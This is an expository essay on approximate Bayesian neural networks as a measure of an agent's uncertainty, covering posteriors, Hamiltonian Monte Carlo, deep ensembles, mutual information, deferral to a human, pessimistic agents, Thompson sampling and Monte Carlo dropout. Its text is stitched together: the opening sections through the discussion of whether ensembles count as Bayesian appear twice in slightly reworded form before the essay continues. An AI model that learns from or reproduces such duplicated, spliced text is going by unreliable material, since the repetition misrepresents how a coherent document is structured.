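# Approximate Bayesian neural networks as a measure of what an agent does not know

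## How a distribution over weights tells an agent what it does not know

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, whereas an ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight. People want the distribution mainly because an ordinary network's output is a poor indicator of when it is wrong. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) puts overconfidence first among the limitations that the Bayesian version addresses.

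Suppose an agent that reads eye scans can either issue a diagnosis or pass the scan to a doctor. Asking the doctor takes up the doctor's time and only helps if the doctor knows something the agent doesn't, so it matters why the agent is unsure. Uncertainty is aleatoric if it comes from randomness in the outcome, which would remain even if the agent had the right model, and epistemic if it comes from not knowing the right model. The usual reference for the distinction is Hüllermeier and Waegeman's (2019) survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. A single network can't make this distinction, because a predicted probability of 0.5 may describe a fair coin or a complete lack of relevant data. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021) point out that a learner committed to one hypothesis has, by construction, zero epistemic uncertainty.

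### Bayes' rule for a network

The Bayesian recipe begins with a prior, p(w), a distribution over weights w that expresses which settings seem plausible before any data arrive. A common choice is a bell curve around zero for every weight. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the labels in the training data D. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

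p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

Weight settings that fit the data and looked plausible to begin with get high posterior density. Ordinary training with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) searches for the single highest point, the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate, and throws the rest away. A Bayesian network keeps the rest and averages its predictions over it. For an input x and an outcome y, that average is the posterior predictive:

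p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Neither this integral nor the term p(D) in Bayes' rule, which is another integral over every possible weight setting, has a closed form, because a network's output depends nonlinearly on its weights. Brute force is infeasible too, since trying ten values for each weight of a million-weight network would take 10 to the power of a million evaluations. In practice, researchers choose a limited number of weight settings and average their predictions. *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2021) gives the usual number as 10 to 100. For large language models, even a rough approximation looks doubtful. *Position: Agentic AI Orchestration Should Be Bayes-Consistent* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) considers a full posterior over such a model's parameters infeasible in realistic systems, and would put the Bayesian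 reasoning in a separate controller that decides when to act, ask or escalate.

The shape of the posterior matters because the agent can use only a few weight settings. The posterior has many modes, each a region of weight space around one good solution. Some are duplicates, because swapping two hidden units together with their connections leaves the network's function unchanged. Others represent different functions that fit the training data about equally well but give different predictions on other inputs. Wilson and Izmailov argue that predictions vary little within a mode and a lot between modes, so a few samples from one mode add little to what a single sample provides.

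The reference method for sampling is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, or HMC. It treats the negative log posterior as a landscape and the current weights as a ball on it. Each round gives the ball a random push, follows its path through many small steps computed from the slope, and then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for simulation error. If this goes on long enough, the accepted points follow the exact posterior. But each small step needs a pass over the whole training set, and a chain can take very long to cross from one mode to another, which is one reason to run several. For a small regression problem, Wilson and Izmailov used 10 chains of 500 samples each as their reference. For image classifiers, researchers have run HMC across hundreds of specialised chips, mostly to provide a reference for checking methods that need less computation.

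A deep ensemble is a simple alternative: train the same network several times from different random starts and see where the copies disagree. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommended five networks, each trained on all the data in a different random order. They also tried the older method of giving each network its own random resample of the data, but this made results worse, probably because such a resample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct examples. For classification, the ensemble averages the predicted probabilities. For regression, each network outputs a mean and a variance, and the ensemble's variance is the average of those variances plus the spread of the means, so noise and disagreement are separate terms. An ensemble of five requires five training runs (which can run in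 parallel), memory for five sets of weights, and five forward passes for every prediction. Most approximations that need less compute try to avoid these requirements.

### Two scores of disagreement

However the agent samples its predictions, it must then reduce them to a number. One standard score is their variance. The other is mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the sampled predictions. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, is zero when the prediction is certain and 0.69 nats when it is split evenly between two outcomes.

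Suppose the averaged prediction is 0.5 for two inputs, each with two possible labels. Every sampled network gives 0.5 on the first input, while half the networks give 0.99 and half give 0.01 on the second.

| | All samples at 0.5 | Half at 0.99, half at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Average entropy of the samples | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.64 |
| Variance of the samples | 0 | 0.24 |

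Both scores distinguish the two inputs, but the averaged prediction does not. For the first input, every network gives each outcome a probability of about one half. For the second, each network gives one outcome a probability close to 1, but which outcome that is varies between networks.

The agent's decision and its loss can determine which score to use. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) defines uncertainty as the loss the agent expects when it acts as well as its beliefs allow. Squared loss then gives variance, and logarithmic loss gives entropy. The paper also warns that mutual information only estimates how much uncertainty would disappear with unlimited further data, and that this estimate can be badly off on finite data.

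### What deferring, pessimism and exploration demand

The most modest use of such a score is deference. The agent scores its inputs and hands the most uncertain ones, say the top 10 percent, to a person. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, formalise this as accepting a chosen fraction of inputs with the lowest scores, and under that rule only the order of the scores matters. Divide every score by a thousand and the same cases go to the doctor. So a posterior that is far too narrow can still do good triage, provided it is too narrow in a way that preserves the ranking. (A threshold fixed in advance at, say, 0.3 nats is another matter, since it depends on the size of the scores.)

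How an agent should rank cases for referral depends on what the person receiving them can do. If a doctor can't predict a random outcome either, referring the case wastes the doctor's time. To minimise errors on the cases it keeps, the agent should rank by total uncertainty, which includes randomness in the outcome itself. Ranking by epistemic uncertainty alone minimises regret, the excess error over the best possible predictor. Paplhám and colleagues propose regret as the proper test of epistemic scores.

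A pessimistic agent needs more from its posterior than a deferring agent does, because its choice depends on the size of the uncertainties as well as their order. It rates each option by a bad but plausible outcome, for instance the 5 percent quantile of the values its sampled networks predict, and picks the option with the highest rating. Suppose option A has a predicted value of 10 with a standard deviation of 4 across the samples, and option B has 8 with a standard deviation of 1. If the samples follow a bell curve, the low quantiles are about 3.4 and 6.4, and the agent takes B. If both standard deviations were a quarter as large, the quantiles would be about 8.4 and 7.6, and the agent would take A. The ranking of the options by uncertainty is the same in both cases, so a deferring agent would act the same way.

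Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, worked out the theory of such an agent in an idealised form. The agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and keeps the top ones until they cover a fraction β of the posterior. It then follows the policy whose worst expected return among those models is highest, so it uses a worst case over models rather than a quantile of value. At each step it also draws one world-model and one model of a mentor from its posterior. It defers to the mentor if the mentor's value under that draw exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent ends up doing at least as well as the mentor while its rate of asking falls to zero.

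Cohen and Hutter's safety proof depends on the scale of the posterior weights. For any event that has never happened, the proof uses a pessimistic copy of the true world-model in which reward drops to zero forever once the event occurs. Until then the copy makes the same predictions as the true model, so experience can't lower its weight relative to the true model's. While the copy stays in the agent's set, a plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent picks something else or calls the mentor. The copy is guaranteed a place in the set only if its posterior weight is above 1 − β. The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is therefore at most (1 − β) divided by the copy's prior weight. If that prior weight is 0.001, keeping the chance to 1 percent requires a β of 0.99999. An approximate posterior that gives unlikely models a hundredth of their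 proper weight could drop the pessimistic copy without any outward sign. The theorem assumes exact inference over a class of models that contains the truth, and Cohen and Hutter say their agent is intractable except for very simple classes.

Exploration is the third use, and Thompson sampling is its standard Bayesian form: draw one model from the posterior, act as if it were true, update the posterior, and repeat. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), a DeepMind paper, gives a small example where predictions for one step at a time don't help. An agent chooses repeatedly among many actions. All but one give a reward of 0 or 1 with known equal probability. The last gives either always 1 or always 0, and the agent doesn't know which. The agent should try that action first, but every action has an expected reward of 0.5, so an agent using single-step predictions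 can't tell them apart and has to guess. Its losses grow with the number of actions, while exact Thompson sampling keeps them bounded. A joint prediction for two tries of the same action would identify the unusual one, because its two rewards must be both 1 or both 0.

A posterior can have the right spread on each input taken separately and still lead to a bad decision, as *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows with an example. A service recommends two films to a stranger who belongs to one of two equally likely types, and it wants at least one film to please. Film 1 delights the first type and bores the second, and film 2 does the reverse. Film 3 pleases the first type with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.5, and film 4 does the reverse. Films 3 and 4 therefore each please a stranger with probability of about 0.62, against 0.5 for films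 1 and 2. Yet recommending films 1 and 2 together succeeds almost always, because one of them suits each type, while films 3 and 4 succeed about 87 percent of the time. A posterior that gets every film's probability right but treats the films as unrelated would rate the first pair at 75 percent and the second at 85, so an agent relying on it would choose the worse pair.

So sampling has to be accurate jointly, across many inputs at once. Wen and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that acts on an approximate joint prediction loses at most √(2d) in expected reward, where d is the expected divergence (a standard measure of mismatch) between its joint prediction and the exact one. Ordinary test scores don't measure joint accuracy. When the DeepMind team compared tuned methods on synthetic problems, most were statistically indistinguishable from a plain network on single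 inputs, and clear differences appeared only on joint predictions for ten inputs.

### Whether an ensemble counts as Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one model in the class is true and hedges only until there is enough data to identify it, while an ensemble combines models into a predictor stronger than any of them. Ensembles then beat many methods with "Bayesian" in their names, and some people concluded that Bayesian deep learning didn't work.

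Wilson and Izmailov reject both the label and the conclusion. Each ensemble member comes from the same class of networks and is trained to maximize the same posterior, and as data accumulate, the posterior and the ensemble both concentrate on one solution. All inference in deep networks is approximate, so they would judge a method only by how close its approximation is. On their small regression problem, 50 separately trained networks came closer to the HMC reference than a single-mode Gaussian approximation did, and drawing more samples from that single mode helped very little.

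I think ensembles can be called Bayesian, in so far as the label matters, but the argument for calling them that covers less than it seems to. It treats the posterior predictive as an integral to be estimated from a few well-spread points, which need not be samples from the posterior. That is fine for estimating an average. But Thompson sampling acts on one draw at a time, so it needs each model to come up as often as it would under the posterior, and nothing in ensemble training ensures this.

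## How a distribution over weights tells an agent what it does not know

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, whereas an ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a network may have from a few hundred to many billions of them. People want the distribution mainly because an ordinary network's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is wrong. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) lists overconfidence first among the limitations that Bayesian neural networks address.

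Suppose an agent that reads eye scans can either issue a diagnosis or pass the scan to a doctor. Asking the doctor takes up the doctor's time and only helps if the doctor knows something the agent doesn't, so it matters why the agent is unsure. Uncertainty is aleatoric if it comes from randomness in the outcome, which would remain even if the agent had the right model, and epistemic if it comes from not knowing the right model. The usual reference for this distinction is the survey by Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. A single network can't distinguish the two, because an output of 0.5 may describe a fair coin or a complete lack of relevant data. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that a learner committed to one hypothesis has, by construction, zero epistemic uncertainty.

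### Bayes' rule for a network

The Bayesian recipe begins with a prior, p(w), a distribution over weights w that expresses which settings seem plausible before any data arrive. A common choice is a bell curve around zero for every weight. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the labels in the training data D. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

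p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

Weight settings that fit the data and looked plausible to begin with get high posterior density. Ordinary training with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) searches for the single highest point, the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate, and throws the rest away. A Bayesian network keeps the rest and averages its predictions over it. For an input x and an outcome y, that average is the posterior predictive:

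p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Neither the integral over weights nor p(D) in Bayes' rule, which is itself an integral over every possible weight setting, has a closed form, because a network's output depends nonlinearly on its weights. Trying every combination of ten values per weight in a million-weight network would take 10 to the power of a million evaluations. In practice, researchers choose a limited number of weight settings and average their predictions. Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, put the usual number at 10 to 100. Even a rough approximation looks doubtful for large language models. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Agentic AI Orchestration Should Be Bayes-Consistent*, regard a full posterior over such a model's parameters as out of reach in realistic systems, and would put the Bayesian reasoning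 in a separate controller that decides when to act, ask or escalate.

With so few weight settings, the shape of the posterior matters a great deal. It has many modes, each a region of weight space around one good solution. Some are duplicates, because swapping two hidden units together with their connections leaves the network's function unchanged. Others represent different functions that fit the training data about equally well but make different predictions on other inputs. Wilson and Izmailov argue that predictions vary little within a mode and a lot between modes, so a few samples from one mode give nearly the same predictions as a single sample.

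The reference method for sampling is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). It treats the negative log posterior as a landscape and the current weights as a ball on it. Each round gives the ball a random push, simulates its path in many small steps using the slope at each, and then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for errors in the simulation. After enough rounds, the distribution of recorded positions converges to the exact posterior. But each small step needs a pass over the whole training set, and a chain can take very long to move from one mode to another, which is one reason to run several. For a small regression problem, Wilson and Izmailov used 10 chains of 500 samples each as their reference. For image classifiers, researchers have run HMC across hundreds of specialised chips, mostly to provide a reference for checking methods that need less computation.

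A deep ensemble is a blunter alternative, in which the same network is trained several times from different random starts and uncertainty is measured by how much the copies disagree. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five networks, each trained on all the data in its own random order. The older method of training each network on a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63 percent of the distinct examples, gave worse results. For classification, the ensemble averages the predicted probabilities. For regression, each network outputs a mean and a variance, and the ensemble's variance is the average of those variances plus the variance of the means, so noise and disagreement enter as separate terms. An ensemble of five requires five training runs (which can run in parallel), five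 sets of weights in memory, and five forward passes for every prediction. Most approximations that use less compute are attempts to avoid these requirements.

### Two scores of disagreement

The agent has to turn its sampled predictions into a number, however it obtained them. One standard score is their variance. The other is mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the sampled predictions. Entropy, −Σ p log p, is zero for a certain prediction and, with natural logarithms, 0.69 nats for an even two-way split.

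Two inputs with two possible labels each can both have an averaged prediction of 0.5, even if every sampled network gives 0.5 on the first input while half the networks give 0.99 and half give 0.01 on the second.

| | All samples at 0.5 | Half at 0.99, half at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average (nats) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Average entropy of the samples (nats) | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0 | 0.64 |
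| Variance of the samples | 0 | 0.24 |

The averaged prediction can't distinguish the two inputs, but either score can. For one input, every sampled network gives a probability of 0.5, so they all predict even odds. For the other, each network gives a probability close to 0 or 1, and half of them predict the opposite outcome from the rest.

The loss attached to an agent's decision can determine which score to use. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) define uncertainty as the loss the agent expects to suffer when it acts as well as its beliefs allow. Squared loss then gives variance, and logarithmic loss gives entropy. They also warn that mutual information only estimates how much uncertainty would disappear with unlimited further data, and that this estimate can be very inaccurate on finite data.

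### What deferring, pessimism and exploration demand

The most modest use of such a score is deference. The agent scores its inputs and hands the most uncertain ones, say the top 10 percent, to a person. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, formalise this as accepting a chosen fraction of inputs with the lowest scores, and under that rule only the order of the scores matters. Divide every score by a thousand and the same cases go to the doctor. So a posterior that is far too narrow can still do good triage, provided it is too narrow in a way that preserves the ranking. (A threshold fixed in advance at, say, 0.3 nats is another matter, since it depends on the size of the scores.)

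How the agent should rank cases for referral depends on what the person receiving them can do. To minimise errors on the cases it keeps, the agent should rank by total uncertainty, which includes irreducible randomness. Ranking by epistemic uncertainty alone minimises regret, the excess error over the best possible predictor. Paplhám and colleagues propose regret as the proper test of epistemic scores. If the doctor can't predict a random outcome either, referring the case wastes the doctor's time.

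A pessimistic agent needs its posterior to get the size of its uncertainty right, not only the ranking. It rates each option by a bad but plausible outcome, such as the 5 percent quantile of the values its sampled networks predict, and picks the option with the highest rating. Suppose option A has a predicted value of 10 with a standard deviation of 4 across the samples, and option B has 8 with a standard deviation of 1. If the samples follow a bell curve, the quantiles are about 3.4 for A and 6.4 for B, so the agent picks B. If both standard deviations were a quarter as large, the quantiles would be about 8.4 and 7.6, and the agent would pick A. The ranking of the options by uncertainty is the same in both cases, so an agent that deferred only by rank would behave the same way in both.

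Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, worked out the theory of an idealised pessimistic agent. The agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight, takes them from the top until they cover a fraction β of the posterior, and follows the policy whose worst expected return among those models is highest. Its pessimism is therefore a worst case over models, not a quantile of value. At each step the agent also draws one world-model and one model of a mentor from its posterior. It defers to the mentor if the mentor's value under that draw exceeds its own pessimistic value by a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the rate at which it defers falls to zero.

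Cohen and Hutter's safety proof depends on the size of small posterior weights. For any event that has never happened, the proof uses a pessimistic copy of the true world-model in which reward drops to zero forever once the event occurs. Until then the copy makes the same predictions as the true model, so experience can't lower its posterior weight relative to the true model's. While the copy stays in the agent's set, a plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent picks something else or calls the mentor. The copy is guaranteed a place in the set if its posterior weight is above 1 − β. The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is therefore at most (1 − β) divided by the copy's prior weight. If that prior weight is 0.001, holding the chance to 1 percent takes a β of 0.99999. An approximate posterior that gives unlikely models a hundredth of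 their proper weight could drop the pessimistic copy without any outward sign. The theorem assumes exact inference over a class of models that contains the truth, and Cohen and Hutter say their agent is intractable except for very simple classes.

Exploration needs predictions about several outcomes together. The standard Bayesian method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one model from the posterior, acts as if it were true, updates the posterior and repeats. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), a DeepMind paper, gives a small example in which single-step predictions don't help. An agent chooses repeatedly among many actions. All but one give a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent knows this. The other always gives 1 or always gives 0, and the agent doesn't know which. The agent should try that action first, but every action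 has an expected reward of 0.5, so single-step predictions can't distinguish it from the rest. A joint prediction about two tries of the same action can, because the odd action must give the same reward both times. An agent using only single-step predictions has to guess, and its losses grow with the number of actions, while exact Thompson sampling keeps them bounded.

An agent can have the right spread on each input taken separately and still choose wrongly, as an example in *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows. A service recommends two films to a stranger who belongs to one of two equally likely types, and it wants the stranger to like at least one. Film 1 delights one type and bores the other, and film 2 does the reverse, so each has a 0.5 chance of pleasing the stranger. Films 3 and 4 each please a viewer with probability 0.73 or 0.5, depending on the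 type, which averages about 0.62. Recommending films 1 and 2 succeeds almost always, because one of them suits whichever type the viewer is, while recommending films 3 and 4 succeeds about 87 percent of the time. A posterior that gets every film's probability right but treats the films as unrelated would put the chance of success at 75 percent for films 1 and 2 and 85 percent for films 3 and 4, so an agent relying on it would recommend films 3 and 4.

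So the samples have to be accurate jointly across many inputs. Wen and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that acts on an approximate joint prediction loses at most √(2d) in expected reward, where d is the expected divergence (a standard measure of mismatch) between its joint prediction and the exact one. Ordinary test scores don't measure joint accuracy. In the synthetic tests of *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks*, most of the tuned methods were statistically indistinguishable from a plain network on single inputs, and clear differences appeared only on joint predictions for ten inputs.

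### Whether an ensemble counts as Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues offered deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one model in the class is true and spreads weight across models only until there is enough data to identify it, while an ensemble combines models into a predictor stronger than any one of them. Ensembles then outperformed many methods labeled Bayesian, and some people concluded that Bayesian deep learning didn't work.

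Wilson and Izmailov reject both the label and the conclusion. Training finds each ensemble member by maximizing the same posterior, and as data accumulate, the posterior and the ensemble both concentrate on one solution. Because all inference in deep networks is approximate, they think methods should be judged only by how close they come to exact inference. On their small regression problem, 50 separately trained networks came closer to the HMC reference than a single-mode Gaussian approximation did, and extra samples from that single mode added very little.

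Wilson and Izmailov are probably right to call deep ensembles Bayesian, in so far as the label matters, but their defence doesn't extend to Thompson sampling. It treats the posterior predictive as an integral and the ensemble members as a few well-spread points for estimating it, and they stress that those points need not be samples from the posterior. That is fine for estimating an average, but Thompson sampling acts on one draw at a time, so it matters how often each model is drawn, and nothing in ensemble training makes those frequencies match the posterior's.

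### Reducible by which data?

Most definitions of epistemic uncertainty, including Shaker and Hüllermeier's, describe it as the part of uncertainty that further information could remove. Gruber and colleagues (2023) objected in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* that this depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. Young (2026) turns the objection into a proof in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, with an example simple enough to check by hand.

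In one example, inputs come from two regions, and all the training data come from region 0, where labels are fair coin flips. In region 1, the label always equals a hidden bit that was set by a single fair coin flip. The agent must predict a label in region 1. Someone who knew the bit would have no uncertainty, so none of the agent's uncertainty is aleatoric, and the mutual information is the full 0.69 nats. A million more training examples from region 0 would leave it at 0.69, but one label from region 1 would reduce it to zero. All of this uncertainty is therefore epistemic by the usual measure, but none of it is by the usual definition, which is uncertainty that more training data would remove. Young addresses this by splitting epistemic uncertainty into sample-reducible uncertainty, which more of the same data removes, and mechanism-reducible uncertainty, which only data from somewhere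 else removes.

The natural reply is that "reducible" always meant reducible in principle, by some data. Young grants that this avoids the contradiction, but says that working systems use the stricter meaning, for instance when they respond to a high epistemic score by collecting more examples from the same source. The example is also extreme. If even a small share of the training data falls in region 1, the uncertainty does decay, though it barely falls until the agent has seen enough examples to expect at least one from that region.

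The same paper shows that ensembles can underestimate what an agent does not know. In a noisy version of the example, where labels in region 1 match the hidden bit nine times in ten, the true mutual information is 0.368 nats. Ensembles of eight small networks gave 0.231 early in training and 0.00035 at the end. Without the hidden bit, the best prediction is 0.5, so every well-trained network predicts 0.5, and their agreement makes the uncertainty look like pure label noise. Faithful posterior samples would have split between 0.9 and 0.1. Calibration checks miss the failure because 0.5 is the correct frequency over many such problems.

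This collapse occurs in networks that learn across many simulated problems, with the bit redrawn each time. Deep ensembles are normally built from networks trained once on one dataset, and for that case Young analyses only a linear model. In that model, the ensemble's disagreement away from the data depends on the scale of the random starting weights, and it equals the exact posterior variance only if that scale matches the prior's. These are toy settings, and they are evidence against using ensembles to approximate the posterior more than against mutual information itself.

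Whom an agent should ask for help depends on which kind of uncertainty it has. More experience of the usual kind resolves sample-reducible uncertainty, while mechanism-reducible uncertainty requires someone who has experienced situations the agent has not. Uncertainty about the pessimistic world-model in Cohen and Hutter's proof is mechanism-reducible, because that model differs from the truth only after an event the agent has never seen, and no amount of history without that event will rule it out.

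## Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout gets a spread of predictions from one trained network by switching parts of it off at random. Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. Each time a training example passes through the network, dropout sets each hidden unit's output to zero with probability p, the dropout rate, and multiplies the surviving outputs by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average signal the same. Each example gets a new random pattern of kept and dropped units, called a mask, so the network can't rely on any particular combination of units.

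Monte Carlo dropout keeps the masks on after training, when users normally turn them off to get one fixed output per input. The agent draws N masks, runs the same input through the network once with each, and takes the mean of the N outputs as its prediction and their variance as its epistemic uncertainty. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies this method to a yes-or-no classifier, averaging the N predicted probabilities. For regression, the agent's total uncertainty is the variance of the outputs plus an estimate of the noise variance.

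Gal and Ghahramani (2015) named the method and gave it a Bayesian justification in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. In one demonstration, they rotated an image of the digit 1 in steps and ran each version through a digit classifier 100 times. The classifier labelled two of the intermediate images as 5, but the scores for competing digits overlapped so much across passes that Gal and Ghahramani thought a sensible system would ask a person for the label.

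### How dropout training becomes approximate inference

Gal and Ghahramani start from a deep Gaussian process, a stack of probability distributions over functions. They approximate each layer with a finite number of random hidden units, which turns the stack into a neural network with a Gaussian prior on its weights. They cannot compute the network's exact posterior, so they use variational inference, which searches a family of simpler distributions for the one closest to the posterior.

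The approximating family of distributions treats the weights leaving each unit as a block. With probability 1 − p, the block comes from a very narrow bell curve around a learned vector m, and with probability p it comes from an equally narrow one around zero. Training adjusts the vectors m to minimise the expected misfit to the data plus a penalty for departing from the prior.

The misfit is an average over all possible draws of the weights, and one random draw per training example gives an unbiased estimate of it. If the bell curves are so narrow that a computer rounds their width to zero, a draw is the learned weights with some units removed. Computing the misfit for that draw is the same as running a training example through the network with a dropout mask.

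The penalty has no exact formula, but for wide layers and narrow bell curves it is approximately a constant plus a multiple of the squared size of the learned weights. That is weight decay. Dividing everything by the number of training examples N and by τ, the inverse of the noise variance, gives the usual dropout objective with a weight decay of

λ = (1 − p) l² / (2Nτ)

where l is larger when the prior is narrower. So a network trained with dropout and this much weight decay has already been fitted as an approximate posterior, and each mask at prediction time is a draw from it.

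The derivation requires a mask before every layer of weights, though Gal and Ghahramani's own digit classifier had one only before its last layer. The penalty also becomes infinite if the width of the bell curves is exactly zero. Gal and Ghahramani work around this by fixing the width at a tiny positive value (10^−33 in their example) and treating the resulting term as a constant. The user picks both the width and the dropout rate, as the tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) points out, and training adjusts only the weights. At most, the derivation can show that dropout finds a good member of this family, not that any member is close to the true posterior.

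### The dropout rate sets the scale

Take a linear unit with weights (1, 1) and input (1, 1), and apply dropout to both inputs. Let z₁ and z₂ be 1 for an input that is kept and 0 for one that is dropped. The output is (z₁ + z₂)/(1 − p), which averages 2. Each z has variance p(1 − p), so the variance of the output is

2p(1 − p)/(1 − p)² = 2p/(1 − p)

The reported variance is 2.0 at p = 0.5 and 0.22 at p = 0.1. Lowering p makes it nine times smaller without giving the unit any data.

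For general weights w and inputs x, the variance is p/(1 − p) times the sum of w²x². If the weights are held fixed, changing the dropout rate p multiplies the variance of every input by the same factor. An agent that defers cases by their variance rank would therefore refer the same ones, while a pessimistic agent might choose differently. The variance also doesn't depend directly on how many training examples resembled the input, since data can affect it only through the weights.

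In a deep network, the weights may adjust enough to cancel the dropout rate's effect on the uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. With tanh hidden units, whose output levels off for large inputs, the two rates gave different uncertainties early in training but almost indistinguishable ones at the end.

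Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, found no such cancellation. They worked out the variance of a linear network that adds up K weights under dropout and learns to match targets with an average of ȳ. After training to convergence, it is

K p(1 − p) ȳ² / (K(1 − p) + p)²

The number of training examples doesn't appear, and neither does the noise in the targets. For 500 weights and an average target of 10, the formula gives 0.05 at a rate of 0.2 and 0.20 at a rate of 0.5. They checked this by training on 3,200 examples:

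| Dropout rate | Formula | Measured, target noise of 1 | Measured, target noise of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.249 |

The noise here is given as a standard deviation. With a broad prior and known noise, exact inference would give a variance of about 0.0003 for the less noisy dataset and 0.03 for the noisier one, a hundredfold difference between two datasets that dropout barely distinguishes.

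The ȳ² in the formula also makes the spread proportional to the size of the prediction. Verdoja and Kyrki saw the same pattern in nonlinear networks whose output layer had no bias term (a learned constant added to the output). An agent deferring by rank would then refer the cases with the largest predicted values, whether or not it knew much about them. A pessimistic agent would generally rank its options as if it had ignored uncertainty, because when the spread is a fixed fraction of the predicted value, so is the low quantile. When Verdoja and Kyrki restored the bias term and trained on noisy data with a constant average, the bias learned that average and the other weights went to zero, so the spread was zero despite the noise. They suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when outputs vary widely.

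People often choose the dropout rate that gives the highest accuracy, but that rate may not give the right spread of predictions. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) describes a search over dropout rates and weight decays in which accuracy peaked at rates between 8 and 18 percent. The final choice was 12.5 percent because it gave the highest accuracy with a weight decay of 0.01.

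### Whether more data narrows the spread

The main objection to Monte Carlo dropout is that its spread need not shrink as evidence accumulates. A lemma in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) states that copying every example in the dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. This is because training minimises a loss averaged over examples and masks, plus a penalty on the weights. Copying the data doesn't change the average, so the same weights are still optimal, and the masks have the same distribution as before. Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, each copy counts as a new observation. If an agent is estimating an average from noisy measurements, a thousand times as many measurements should cut its variance about a thousandfold.

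Osband and colleagues call the lemma "somewhat contrived". It assumes that the dropout rate is fixed, that the loss is an average rather than a sum, and that the penalty doesn't depend on the dataset size N. The last assumption conflicts with Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, in which weight decay shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The lemma doesn't apply if their formula is used, but this helps little, because weaker decay allows larger weights, which increase the spread in the linear unit. Verdoja and Kyrki's calculation has no weight decay, and its variance still doesn't fall with more data.

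A better reply is to learn the dropout rate. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that a fixed rate is a defect, because a network could then remove its epistemic uncertainty only by setting its weights to zero, which would prevent it from fitting the data. They restore a term in the variational penalty that depends only on the dropout rate, which users can ignore while the rate is fixed. This term favours a rate of 0.5, but its influence relative to the data shrinks as 1/N, where N is the number of data points, so the rate should fall towards zero as data are added. Gradient descent can't adjust the rate through masks made of zeros and ones, so they use a smooth approximation whose values lie between 0 and 1, mostly near the ends. Each layer then learns its own rate along with its weights.

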